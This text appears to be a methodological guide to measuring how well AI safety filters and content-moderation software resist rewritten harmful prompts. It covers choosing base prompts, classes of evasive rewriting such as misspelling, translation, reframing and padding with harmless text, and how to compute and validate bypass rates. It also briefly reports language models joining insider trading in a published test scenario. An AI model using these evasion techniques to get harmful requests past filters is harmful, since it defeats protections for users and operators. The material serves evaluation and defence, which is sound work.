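Severity also affects how well filters resist attacks. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples based on the EU AI Act and added text designed to mislead the filter. Filters resisted much better in the eight categories that correspond to banned practices than in categories with less strict rules. WildGuard, the most robust of the five filters tested, almost never failed on the banned practices. A grid of only the most severe requests would therefore probably understate the effect of rewriting.

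Base prompts of any severity should be plainly worded. *AILuminate* includes prompts that represent two kinds of user, one who asks directly and one who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading context. Adding a context is a relation in a metamorphic grid, so only the direct requests are suitable as base prompts. If the tester used the others, they would be applying relations to prompts that already contain one.

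Near-duplicates make a set look larger than it is. If 100 base prompts consist of ten versions each of ten requests, the filter will probably treat the versions of each request alike, and the results may be little more informative than those from ten prompts. The risk is greatest when a language model writes prompts in bulk. *AILuminate* allowed its suppliers to produce variants of an original prompt only if they were not essentially the same prompt.

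Moshood and colleagues used a numerical rule for their rewritten prompts, which could serve for base prompts as well. They compared the words in two prompts and calculated the Jaccard distance:

1 − (number of words in both prompts / number of distinct words in the two prompts together)

They kept a new prompt only if its distance from the original request, and from every version of that request already kept, was at least 0.4. This left 1,849 prompts from 87 of the 97 requests. A threshold of 0.2 would have left 11,081 prompts from all 97 requests, and a threshold of 0.6 only 205 prompts from 48. A strict threshold can remove whole requests, so the tester should recheck the quotas afterwards. Counting shared words also misses prompts that make the same request in different words, so someone should still read each group.

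### Prompts that the filter may have seen in training

A filter trained on published prompts may catch those prompts and still miss similar requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

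These gaps are hard to interpret because several hundred of the public prompts were harmless conversations, while nearly all the new ones were meant to be harmful. A filter that passes almost everything would therefore score higher on the public set even if it had never seen any of it. LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked only 21.8% of all the harmful prompts in the study, so it was about equally poor at catching public and new ones, even though its score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Passing almost everything doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, which blocked 82.0% of the harmful prompts overall.

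The new prompts also differed in style. Young framed many of them as business, research or security enquiries, whereas many of the public ones state a harmful purpose openly. One of the new prompts is a general question about which measures protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. The sample was also small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that any filter had trained on the public prompts. A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in category, severity and style, so that the only difference was whether the prompts had been published.

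Published prompts can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Aithos, a foundation that studies the reliability of AI decisions, describes an experiment with a 2023 prompt that gives a language model the chance to take part in insider trading. Aithos wrote 200 variants of the prompt and ran each one 100 times per model. With the published wording, Qwen 3 took part in insider trading in about 31% of runs and LLaMA 3.3 did so in more than 85%. With much shorter variants, both models almost always refused.

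Aithos suspects that models do worse on and near the published prompt because they were exposed to it during training. The evidence is mixed. Qwen 3 did about as badly on variants of similar length, so the exact wording wasn't decisive. Claude Haiku 3, which Aithos believes was not trained on the prompt, also did worse near the published version. Aithos suggests that, for such older models, the prompt may simply be very good at producing the behaviour. That could be true of the newer models too, since researchers are more likely to publish a scenario that makes models fail. In either case, a well-known prompt is a poor substitute for a random draw from its category.

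### Keeping only the prompts that the filter blocks

Some testers run the base prompts through the filter first and keep only those it blocks. This is correct for the violation rate, which covers only rewrites of blocked prompts, but wrong for the bypass rate, because it removes the filter's most obvious failures, the harmful prompts that get through without rewriting.

Suppose a filter blocks 70 of 100 base prompts, and the tester applies ten relations to each. Of the 700 follow-up prompts from blocked originals, 35 get past the filter. Of the 300 from originals that the filter missed, 270 get past it. If every follow-up is valid, the bypass rate is 305 in 1,000, or 30.5%. If the tester drops the 30 missed prompts at the start, only 700 follow-ups remain and the rate is 5%. That is the correct violation rate, but a reader who mistook it for the bypass rate would underestimate the bypass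 rate by a factor of about six.

*MTTM* discarded 69% of one set of messages in this way. Kang and colleagues made a similar selection when they compared five filters under attack, using only examples that all five had flagged before the attack. On this subset, WildGuard let through 3.8% of the attacked examples about legal misuse, compared with about 36% of the unsafe legal examples in the main test. They report both results, but a reader who saw only the 3.8% would think that WildGuard caught nearly all legal misuse.

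Testing all five filters on one shared subset is fairer than testing each on only the prompts it blocked. With separate subsets, a weak filter would be tested on mostly easy prompts, and might seem more robust than a strong filter tested on harder ones. However, the weakest filter limits the size of the shared subset. LLM Guard, another of the five, flagged only 33% of the unsafe code-generation examples, so the subset can include at most about a third of them. Adding a sixth, weaker filter could shrink the subset further and change the other five filters' scores.

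The effect is smaller when a system misses few base prompts. LEST counted only requests that the model had refused in their original form. Moshood and colleagues confirmed a failure after rewriting in 11 of 167 combinations of model and request, or 6.6%. The models had complied with seven other requests without rewriting. Including those would raise the rate to 18 of 174, or 10.3%, although this figure relies on automated judgements of the seven answers.

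Some of the missed prompts may not be harmful, which is a reasonable argument for dropping them, but reviewers can check this by comparing the prompts with the policy beforehand. A filter's decision can't show whether a prompt was harmless or the filter made an error, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

Screening the prompts with a different filter carries a similar risk, because filters may share weaknesses. Moshood and colleagues used WildGuard to remove rewritten prompts that it classified as harmless. That was reasonable in a test of language models, but in a test of filters it could remove many of the harmful prompts that the tested filter misses. They skipped this step for the fairness prompts because they had noticed that WildGuard classified some harmful ones as harmless.

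Replacing the missed prompts with new ones completely hides how often the filter misses base prompts. A tester who wants 100 blocked base prompts might keep drawing until the list is full. That would take about 111 draws for a filter that misses 10% of base prompts and about 200 for one that misses half, but both grids would have 100 rows and no missed base prompts.

The tester can avoid all this by keeping every prompt on the frozen list, recording the filter's decision on each original, and leaving out the originals the filter missed only when calculating the violation rate. In the example with 100 base prompts, this requires 300 extra filter decisions.

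### Public sets, fresh prompts and outside holders

A public set of harmful prompts takes little effort to obtain and lets other testers repeat the work on the same prompts. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. They prefer new data, and ask anyone who reuses a set to explain the changes and compare results on the old and new versions. Filter testers who use a public set should likewise list the prompts they removed and the rule that each prompt did not break. The developer may still have trained the filter on the remaining prompts.

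Fresh prompts can be written to fit the policy exactly, and a filter released before they were written can't have been trained on them. But they give the writer more influence over the result. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Using several writers who work from the written rules and have never tried the filter should reduce this bias. The developer of a commercial filter may also store the prompts a tester sends and later train on them, so fresh prompts may not stay unseen.

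The third option is for an outside party to hold the prompts. For *AILuminate*, MLCommons hired three suppliers to write new prompts, spread evenly across the categories and the two kinds of user. It then drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, a practice set for developers and an official set for grading. MLCommons publishes 10% of the practice set and keeps the official set confidential. It can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set to check for overfitting, where a system does well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones.

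With this arrangement, neither the developer nor a critic of the filter chooses the prompts. But outsiders can't inspect the official set, so they have to trust the holder's quality control. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, which covers at most 750 prompts across four languages, while the English sets alone contain 24,000.

A small team can get some of the same protection by asking another group to draw the prompts and withhold them until the team has chosen its relations. For most tests, a mixture of public and private prompts is probably best. The tester can use the public prompts for comparison with other work and the private prompts, written to the same quotas, for the main result, and report the rates for each set separately.

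## Choosing the relations

Once the base prompts are final, the tester has to decide how to rewrite them. The choice of relations can change the bypass rate as much as the choice of prompts, so the tester should write down a reason for including each relation before running the filter.

### What makes a relation usable

A usable relation preserves the harm, applies to every base prompt, runs without knowledge of the filter's answer, and represents something that users do.

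Relations differ greatly in how often they remove the harm, and one that often does so leaves the tester with few valid cells. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, took questions that invite a language model to express a prejudice and rewrote each in six ways. Another model then checked whether each rewrite kept the question's meaning. Of 534 sampled rewrites, 41 (7.7%) failed. Most of the failures came from a single relation, which reverses a description by using a negation or an opposite. Each relation supplied 89 of the rewrites, so at least 21 of the 89 from this relation failed, or nearly a quarter.

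A relation that works on only some base prompts leaves gaps in the grid, and its rate covers a different set of prompts from the other rates. These gaps can be hard to see. For most of its relations, *MTTM*, the 2023 test of text moderation software, altered only the 20 words most typical of each set of toxic messages. If a message contained none of those words, these relations would have left it unchanged, and the software would have repeated its decision. A tester should count how many prompts each relation changes.

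The rewriting must depend only on the prompt. Some attack programs repeatedly query the filter and change the text until it passes. *MTTM* compared its relations with two such programs, which took about 73 and 605 times as long because they made so many queries. Their success rates depend on how many attempts they get, so they don't belong in the same grid as relations that get one attempt. Revising a rewrite by hand after seeing the filter's decisions creates the same problem.

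*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* has this problem in its definition of an ideal relation, under which people should give the original and altered clips the same label but the software should give them different ones. A tester who followed this definition strictly would keep only the relations that the software fails.

The tester also has to describe each relation exactly enough for someone else to repeat it. *MTTM* used two versions of a relation that inserts extra characters into words, differing only in the kind of character. Baidu's software missed none of the malicious advertisements after one version and 49.3% after the other. Altering every listed word in a message also produced more errors than altering half of them. The tester should therefore record the kind and number of changes, the version of any software that makes them, and the random seed.

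### Relations taken from real messages

Relations that a tester invents may not resemble anything users do. *MTTM* derived its relations from real messages. It sampled 2,000 at random from public datasets of Twitter posts, text-message spam, comments on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive sentences from Chinese online communities. Three annotators judged whether each message was toxic and whether its author had deliberately altered it to evade moderation. They found 1,476 toxic messages, 121 of them deliberately altered, and *MTTM* sorted the alterations into eleven relations.

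They then used each relation to produce 100 test sentences, 1,100 in all, and asked two annotators to rate them from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.51 for whether the sentence was toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might alter a message that way. This suggests that the relations were mostly sound, though one could still have scored much lower than the others.

The paper's headline error rates of 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei are maximums, like the 83.9% for Google. The table below gives each product's range and a simple average of the eleven single-relation rates in the paper's results.

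| Software | Content | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Abuse | 19.4% | 56.4% | 83.9% |
| Google | Pornography | 8.3% | 27.0% | 51.6% |
| Baidu | Abuse | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.0% |
| Baidu | Malicious advertisements | 0.0% | 35.4% | 52.2% |
| Baidu | Pornography | 0.0% | 26.1% | 42.4% |
| Huawei | Abuse | 0.0% | 46.3% | 77.4% |
| Huawei | Malicious advertisements | 0.0% | 49.4% | 82.5% |
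| Huawei | Pornography | 0.0% | 33.4% | 49.3% |

Baidu's highest rate is slightly above the 51% in the abstract. All the figures are violation rates. For malicious advertisements, they cover only the originals that each company's software had flagged, which were 280 of 1,000 for Baidu and 288 of 1,000 for Huawei.

Even the averages depend on which relations are counted and how they are weighted. The eleven rates include two for the inserted-character relation and none for the relation that no software failed. Adding that relation as a zero would lower Google's average for abuse from 56.4% to 51.7%. Weighting the relations by how often users employed them would instead raise the average to about 62%. Of the 121 altered messages, 44 replaced words with similar-sounding ones, while only three surrounded the toxic sentence with harmless text.

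Frequencies from 121 messages are rough, and collecting real messages misses some evasions. Annotators can spot deliberately swapped letters, but a reworded message looks like any other. That may be why none of the eleven relations is a paraphrase. Public datasets may also lack messages that moderators had already removed, which would overrepresent tricks that worked at the time.

The error rates are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe products from 2023 or earlier and developers can train on relations like these once they know them. *MTTM* showed this by retraining a small research classifier with 300 of the messages it had misclassified. The classifier's error rate had ranged from 12.0% to 76.2% for single relations. After retraining, it was at most 5.9%, and accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed.

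The same research group extended the method to other media. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined 5,000 images from social media and found 240 with disguised toxic text, from which they derived 21 relations. Scribbling over the picture appeared in 46.3% of the 240 images, while seven other relations appeared in only one image each. An unweighted average over the 21 would give a relation seen once the same weight as one seen about 111 times.

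The audio successor, *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, appeared in 2025. Twenty annotators checked 2,000 altered clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok, and 1,603 passed. Twelve of the 14 relations change the sound, for instance its speed or echo, and the other two change pronunciation or fluency. According to the results section, the "up to" figures in the abstract, such as 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent, are averages. Single relations ranged from 0% to 96.7% for Gladia and from 0% to 100% for Tencent. The audio paper's 38.6% is therefore not comparable with the text paper's 83.9%, which is a maximum.

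The audio relations may test transcription as well as classification. The researchers believe that most of the products turn speech into text and then classify the text. If so, a distorted clip may get through because the transcription failed, even though the classifier would have flagged the correct words. The failure still matters to anyone who relies on the product, but retraining the classifier may not fix it.

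### Five classes of rewriting

Most relations for text prompts belong to one of five classes: spelling and formatting noise, paraphrase, translation and mixed language, changed framing, and added harmless text. In every class, if the filter blocked the base prompt and the follow-up prompt is still harmful, the filter should block the follow-up too.

Spelling and formatting noise changes how the words look but leaves the request readable. It is easy to automate and can be applied to any prompt, and light changes usually preserve the meaning. It largely measures how well the software cleans up text before classifying it. On two noise relations in *MTTM*, Baidu's and Huawei's products made almost no errors, whereas Google's missed 57.1% and 68.2% of the abusive messages. *MTTM* attributes such differences to rules that remove unusual characters, and cites a Baidu patent that describes them.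 Heavy noise can make a prompt unreadable to people and to the protected model, so the tester should keep it light enough that both still understand the request. Noise relations can also easily take up too much of a list, because small variants are so simple to write. In *MTTM*, ten of the eleven relations change characters or words, so an average over all eleven mostly measures resistance to altered spelling and vocabulary.

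A paraphrase expresses the same request in different words. The evidence on filters comes mainly from the guard-model tests by Pinneri and Louizos. They examined answers that the guard models rated confidently safe, confidently unsafe, or in between, with scores from 0.25 to 0.75. The label flipped for 24% to 83% of the in-between answers, depending on the guard model, and for fewer than 1% of the confidently safe ones.

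Those rates depend on the number of paraphrases and the score bands as well as on the guard models. An answer counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases crosses the threshold, so adding paraphrases can only raise the rate. For one ShieldGemma model, the flip rate in the middle band fell from 50% to 3% after temperature scaling. This scaling spreads or compresses the scores but leaves every decision at the 0.5 threshold unchanged, so it must have changed which answers fell in the band. A tester who uses paraphrase as a relation should fix the number of paraphrases per prompt and count slips among all harmful prompts, regardless of their scores.

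A strong change of style seems to be a different relation from an ordinary paraphrase. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers in four theatrical or formal styles, including mock Shakespeare and legal language, the flip rate among confidently safe answers rose to between 6% and 49%. On these new styles, their consistency training reduced flips among confidently unsafe answers for all six models, but increased flips among confidently safe answers for three. A filter that does well on one paraphrase relation may therefore do badly on another.

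*When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, a workshop paper by the same researchers, Pinneri and Louizos, also found large changes in scores after minor changes of style. It presents only the evaluation method, without the retraining, and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Both papers concern paraphrased answers, so the flip rates for paraphrased prompts could be higher or lower. The main risk with this class is that a language model makes the request milder when rewording it, or leaves out the detail that made it harmful.

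Translation can cover the whole prompt or only some of its words. The filter should still block the translated request if the protected model understands the language, since a user could then obtain the same help. *MTTM* translated individual words, from English to Spanish and from Chinese to English. Its error rates for this relation ranged from 32.7% to 76.3% across the three commercial products, the highest minimum of any single relation. In the newer experiment by Zhou and colleagues, translating whole prompts into Chinese clearly increased harmful answers from only one of five language models. The two results are hard to compare because the systems, dates and methods differ, and neither is good evidence of how a current filter handles languages such as Swahili or Bengali.

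A word translated without its context may take on the wrong meaning, and translation software may handle some languages much worse than others. The tester should have a fluent speaker check the translations in each language, and should report a separate rate for each language. If the developer states that the filter supports only certain languages, it makes sense to separate these from the rest, because a slip in one of them contradicts the developer's claim. The buyer also needs to know about slips in unsupported languages that the protected model can answer in, since these are gaps in protection.

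Changed framing keeps the request but presents it as, for example, a hypothetical question or an academic discussion. Salimian and colleagues tested both of these framings on six language models with 385 questions and measured the share of questions that drew no biased answer. The hypothetical framing made no statistically significant difference for any model. With the academic framing, the share fell from 64.4% to 52.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo but rose from 49.1% to 56.9% for GPT-4o-mini. The rise could easily be due to chance, because the researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. The fall has stronger statistical support. These results concern biased answers and mostly small models, so they show only that the same framing can affect systems differently.

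The expected decision is most open to dispute in the framing class. A policy may allow fiction about a crime but forbid instructions for committing it, so a change of framing can turn a forbidden request into a permitted one. The tester can check, as for base prompts, whether a fully compliant answer to the reframed prompt would still break the rule. If the result depends on the base prompt, the relation doesn't apply to every prompt and needs to be worded more narrowly or reported separately.

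One relation adds harmless text before, after or around the original request, which stays unchanged. A filter should still block the combined text because the harmful part is still there. With this relation, *MTTM* found no errors for Huawei but error rates of 41.7% and 50.0% for Google. Salimian and colleagues searched a collection of 435,612 sentences for one related to each question and put it before the question. All six models gave biased answers more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four. In LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of questions without a biased answer fell from 61.3% to 33.8%, the largest effect of any single relation in the experiment.

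The added text has to be harmless and must not change the request, which can be hard to ensure. In one of Salimian and colleagues' examples, the retrieved sentence described both groups in the question as degraded. This may have encouraged the biased answer that followed, although they regard the added sentences as neutral. A tester can reduce the risk by using a fixed set of passages on unrelated subjects, sending each to the filter alone, and replacing any that it blocks before running the grid.

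Testers can also combine relations, since users may well paraphrase a request and add text to it. Combining relations doesn't always produce more errors. In tests of Google's software on abusive messages, *MTTM* found an error rate of 75.1% with combinations and 83.9% with the worst single relation. Ten relations can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a tester who tries combinations freely gets many extra chances to find a failure. The simplest solution is to choose a few combinations in advance and treat each as a separate relation.

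### Relations that should change the decision

All the relations so far require the filter to repeat its decision. Directional relations specify how the decision or score should change when the meaning changes. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) uses such relations for sentiment analysis and summarization. When a rewrite changes the meaning, for example by replacing a word with its opposite, the outputs for the original and the rewrite should differ.

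Two directional relations are useful for a filter. Let x be a harmful prompt that the filter blocks, let R(x) be the same prompt without its harmful element, and let A(x) be the prompt with a second harmful request added. The expected results are

f(R(x)) = pass

s(A(x)) ≥ s(x)

where f is the filter's decision and s is its score for harmfulness, as before. Suppose a prompt consists of background information and a forbidden request, [X]. Removing [X] should lift the block. Adding another forbidden request, [Y], should not lower the score.

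The removal relation can expose a filter that reacts to a topic or word instead of the request. Such a filter may block every rewrite and have a bypass rate of zero, but it will also block the harmless text left after the harmful part is removed. The relation resembles a benign control, but has the advantage that the harmless prompt closely matches the harmful one. It doesn't work as a test if the remaining text still breaks the policy, or if the tester removes so much that the two prompts have little in common.

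The addition relation requires access to the scores, because the filter already blocks the original. Without them, the tester would miss a large fall that stays above the threshold, such as from 0.95 to 0.60 when t = 0.5. The tester should allow for small random differences in the scores before calling a fall a violation.

When Hyun and colleagues combined meaning-preserving and meaning-changing relations, they couldn't determine in advance whether the outputs should match, so they used a measure of text similarity to decide. It is better not to mix the two in a safety test. The bypass rate also has to exclude results from the removal relation, because the filter should pass the follow-up prompt.

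### Searching for failures and estimating a rate

A developer who wants to fix a filter needs relations that reveal as many failures as possible, but a buyer who wants to know how often rewritten requests get through needs relations chosen for reasons other than how many failures they reveal. Results gathered for one purpose can't replace results gathered for the other.

Hyun and colleagues automated the search for failures with a program that formed random groups from 240 relations. It ran each group on a language model and scored it by how many failures it found and how much text the model had to process. The program kept the better groups, swapped relations between them, made random changes and repeated the process for up to 1,200 rounds. To avoid rewarding nonsense, it multiplied each failure rate by the similarity between the original and rewritten texts. In their example, a relation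 with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07.

All four versions of this search did better than random selection on both tasks and both models tested. The same three kinds of alteration kept appearing in the best groups. The search is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate of one of these groups does not estimate how the model usually behaves.

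Suppose 200 of 240 relations have a true bypass rate of 5% and the other 40 have a rate of 50%. The average over all 240 is 12.5%. If a search returns ten of the worst 40, their measured bypass rate will be about 50%, four times the average. Running the ten on new base prompts would correct for chance, but the rate would stay close to 50% because the search selected relations that the filter handles badly.

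A fixed list avoids this if the tester chooses it without using the filter's decisions. For example, a tester might choose ten relations, two from each of the five classes, so that the many possible kinds of noise don't dominate. Each entry would state the exact procedure, the expected decision, the evidence that users rewrite prompts this way, and any base prompts to which the relation doesn't apply. Weighting the relations equally is still a choice, and the average doesn't necessarily describe real traffic. But readers can see how the tester chose the list and recalculate the average with other weights.

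A team can both search for failures on one set of prompts and use the fixed list to estimate the failure rate on another. It should then report the search results as a list of known weaknesses, each with its own rate on new prompts, and exclude them from the average.

### Dropped relations and later additions

Testers nearly always try more relations than they report. Unusually, Salimian and colleagues disclose a seventh relation, which added the word "all" before the names of groups. They found that it was ineffective for detecting bias and often made the models look less biased, which they attribute to a softer tone in the questions.

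A tester should drop such a relation if the added word changed what the question asked, whatever the models answered. But if the meaning stayed the same and the models just gave fewer biased answers, dropping the relation makes rewriting look more harmful than it was. Salimian and colleagues' explanation mixes these two reasons. They give no figures for the seventh relation, so readers can't work out how much it would have changed the averages.

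For LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of questions without a biased answer was 61.3% for the original questions and 53.6% on average for the six reported relations. If the unreported seventh relation had produced, say, 64.3%, the average over all seven would have been 55.1%, and the apparent effect of rewriting would have shrunk from 7.7 percentage points to 6.2. The main finding would still hold, but a tester who dropped several relations in this way could create an apparent effect where none existed.

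A tester who finds a fault in a relation should therefore still report the relation, with its results and the reason for excluding it. The reason should be about the prompts, for instance that reviewers found the harm missing from a third of them, and not about how well or badly the filter handled the relation.

New tricks will appear after the tester has fixed the list. The tester should run each new relation on all the base prompts and report it separately, with the date and the reason for adding it. Suppose ten relations on 100 base prompts produce 120 slips in 1,000 valid cells, a bypass rate of 12%. The tester then hears of an eleventh relation, tries it, and finds 60 slips in 100 valid cells. Combining the results would raise the rate to 16.4%, mainly because the tester had heard of a trick that works. The report should instead give 12% for the original list and 60% for the added relation.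 The new relation can join the main list in the next edition, which should be fixed before anyone runs the next version of the filter. The tester should then also calculate the new version's rate on the original ten relations, so that readers can compare the two versions.

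## Checking that a rewritten prompt is still harmful

Even a well-chosen relation can produce rewrites that have lost the harm, and counting these as slips can greatly inflate the bypass rate.

Suppose a tester applies one relation to 200 base prompts, and 160 of the rewrites are still harmful while 40 are not. The filter passes 20 of the harmful rewrites and 36 of the harmless ones. The bypass rate is 20 in 160, or 12.5%. A tester who didn't check the rewrites would count 56 bypasses in 200, or 28%, even though the filter was right to pass 36 of those 56.

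### False alarms in 560,000 tests

Cho and colleagues' study of 560,000 language-task tests provides the most evidence on such errors. They searched 1,024 papers, found 191 relations in the 44 papers that defined any, and chose 36 of those relations. Of the violations they examined by hand, 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms.

The paper's introduction gives an average "true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", although FP normally stands for false positive. The detailed results show that the 60% refers to real faults. They also put the sample at 967 violations, while the introduction says 937.

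Cho and colleagues calculated the 38% from a sample of three violations for each combination of model, task and relation. A relation that rarely failed therefore counts as much as one that failed thousands of times, so the 38% is not the share of false alarms among all the violations. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a later paper about their testing software, reports that the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The extremes may rest on few cases, since a relation used for only one task contributed at most nine violations to the sample.

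False alarms most often came from rewrites that changed the text too much or too little. For example, a relation that misspells words turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. A filter test avoids the false alarms that came from comparing differently worded answers, so its share of false alarms could be lower than 38%. It could also be higher, because harmful prompts are harder to rewrite automatically than film reviews or exam questions.

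Repeating a test doesn't remove false alarms of this kind. When Cho and colleagues ran failed tests ten times, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad rewriting recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the real faults. The faulty text is the same each time, so the result tends to be the same too. A filter that passes a rewrite in all ten runs may be correct each time, because the rewrite may no longer be harmful.

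The risk is greater with programs that keep altering a text until a classifier changes its decision, because they can succeed by removing the harm. *MTTM* cites earlier findings that such programs changed the meaning in around 40% of cases.

### Writing the follow-up prompts once

The tester should produce all the follow-up prompts before running the filter, save the exact text, and send the same text to every filter in the comparison. Some rewriting models give different output each time, so rerunning the same instructions may not reproduce the prompts.

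Many language models are bad at paraphrasing harmful prompts because their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests. A model asked for a paraphrase may apologize instead. If a script sends that apology to the filter as the follow-up prompt, the filter passes it and the grid shows a false slip. A model may also paraphrase the prompt but make it less harmful, which is harder to notice.

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this by using translation software and a rule-based program for three of their four rewritten forms, since these tools process text regardless of its content. They scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 by the characters it shared with the original, and accepted it only if the score was between 0.30 and 0.88. A higher score means that the prompt has hardly changed, and a lower score means that its meaning may have drifted. When a rewrite failed the automatic checks,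 they flagged it for manual review instead of silently replacing it.

A similarity score can't show that a rewritten prompt is still harmful. Changing one word can make a request harmless and leave the score near 1, while a faithful Chinese translation of a harmful request is still harmful but shares almost no characters with the English. The score is useful only for choosing which rewrites someone should check first.

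The fourth form, indirect framing, requires restructuring the request, so Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the five models they tested. Cho and colleagues also used one of their three tested models for the more complex rewrites, and *LLMORPH* uses the model under test for rewriting unless the user chooses another. For a filter test, a rewriting model from a different developer is safer, because the filter's developer may have trained the filter on text from its own models.

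Indirect framing removed the harm most often. Using a judge model, Zhou and colleagues found that only 82.4% of the 370 indirect prompts kept their harmful intent, so 65 had lost it. If the tester left in the prompts that had lost their harmful intent, even a perfect filter would seem to have a bypass rate of about 18% on the indirect prompts and 6% to 8% on the other forms.

In their own experiment, which counted harmful answers, the rewrites that had lost their harmful intent made indirect framing look less dangerous than it was, because a model usually gives a harmless answer to a harmless question. In a filter test, the same rewrites make it look more dangerous, so a tester can't assume that an error will have the same effect in both kinds of test.

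The 82.4% is approximate. The same model judged both whether the intent survived and whether the answers were harmful, so a blind spot could affect both results. A person checked a sample of its judgements on answers, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check of its judgements on intent.

### What has to survive

Raters need a definition of "still harmful" that they can apply to each prompt. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark with 538 base prompts and 8,877 rewrites. Every rewrite must keep the original's risky entity, the action, the target and the direction of judgement (whether the text supports or opposes what it describes).

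If a base prompt asks for instructions for doing [X] to [Y], a rewrite that asks about the history of [X] no longer asks how to do it. A rewrite that replaces [Y] with a fictional object may no longer involve the same target, and one that asks how to prevent [X] asks for the opposite. All three could keep most of the original vocabulary, so someone reading quickly might accept them as still harmful.

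C-SafeQA also requires each rewrite to use a clear mechanism, not merely paraphrase, and each method to test an identifiable ability, such as recognising risk in another language. The rule against paraphrase doesn't suit a grid that includes paraphrase as a relation. But the requirement for a clear mechanism is useful, because if a translation also softens the request, the tester can't tell which change affected the filter.

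Yang and colleagues checked whether every rewrite kept the original meaning and was valid Chinese. Nine of their 21 methods apply only to the 269 base prompts written as statements, and the other 12 apply to all 538, which makes 9 × 269 + 12 × 538 = 8,877 combinations. The benchmark contains exactly that many rewrites, so reviewers presumably corrected or replaced any that failed. Correcting a rewrite is reasonable before the filter has run, but afterwards a tester could keep correcting the same prompt until the filter gave the desired decision.

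### Rating without the filter's decision

A rater who knows that the filter passed a prompt may look harder for signs that the prompt was harmless, especially if the rater works for the filter's developer. A critic of the filter has the opposite incentive. Raters should therefore not see the filter's decision, and the simplest way to ensure this is to finish the rating before running the filter.

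Cho and colleagues did the reverse because their examiners had to see the model's outputs to judge whether each violation was a real fault. But they examined only violations, and a filter tester who checks only the prompts that got through biases the result. In the example with 200 rewrites, this tester would remove the 36 harmless prompts that the filter passed but not the four it blocked, which would stay in the denominator as if the filter had correctly stopped them. The result would be 12.2% instead of 12.5%. This error is small, but it would be larger if the filter blocked many harmless prompts.

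Raters should also see the rewrite before the original. After reading a clear request for [X], a rater may recognise the same request in a garbled version that would be unintelligible on its own. *MTTM* guarded against this by shuffling the originals and rewrites together and having annotators judge the toxicity of one sentence at a time.

A rater can then read each follow-up prompt alone and decide whether a fully compliant answer would break the written policy. Next, the rater compares the prompt with the original and decides whether the request is still the same. Without this comparison, a rewrite that had become a different harmful request would count as valid, and the tester would be measuring the effect of a new topic along with the effect of the relation.

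A grid of 200 base prompts and ten relations has 2,000 follow-up prompts, so two raters would make 4,000 sets of judgements. Testers with less time may want language models to do part of the work. Yang and colleagues had three models label each answer, and human experts inspected 20% of the cases where all three agreed, 40% where one disagreed, and 80% where all three differed.

However, automated raters may share the filter's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues tested seven automated safety judges, and all seven missed more unsafe answers under the same two relations, which hide a message in the structure of the text. People should therefore check at least every rewrite that the automated raters reject and a random sample of those they accept from each relation.

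### Agreement and the exclusion rule

Two raters will sometimes disagree, and the tester should report how often. The usual measure is kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The result depends heavily on how the tester calculates chance agreement. Suppose two raters judge 100 rewrites. Both call 92 harmful and two harmless, so they agree on 94%. They disagree on the other six, and each rater calls three of those harmless. Cohen's kappa, the most common version, bases chance agreement on how often each rater used each label. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, and κ is about 0.37. Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing rater would use both labels equally often, so chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.88.

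Both numbers are correct. The raters agreed on most of the prompts, but on only two of the eight that at least one of them considered harmless. The tester may have to exclude any of those eight, so all the counts are worth reporting alongside kappa.

*MTTM* reports a Randolph's kappa of 0.81 and an average toxicity rating of 4.51 out of 5. The average could be that high if every sentence scored 4 or 5, or if 88% scored 5 and 12% scored 1. The share of rewrites below a fixed cutoff would be more informative.

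The tester also needs a rule for rewrites the raters disagree on, because the rule can change the bypass rate. Suppose both raters consider 85 of 100 rewrites harmful, and the filter passes eight of these. The raters disagree on another nine, and the filter passes six of them. Excluding the disputed rewrites gives a bypass rate of 8 in 85, or 9.4%. Including them gives 14 in 94, or 14.9%. Having a third rater settle each dispute is probably the best solution, but the tester has to choose the rule before seeing which rewrites got through.

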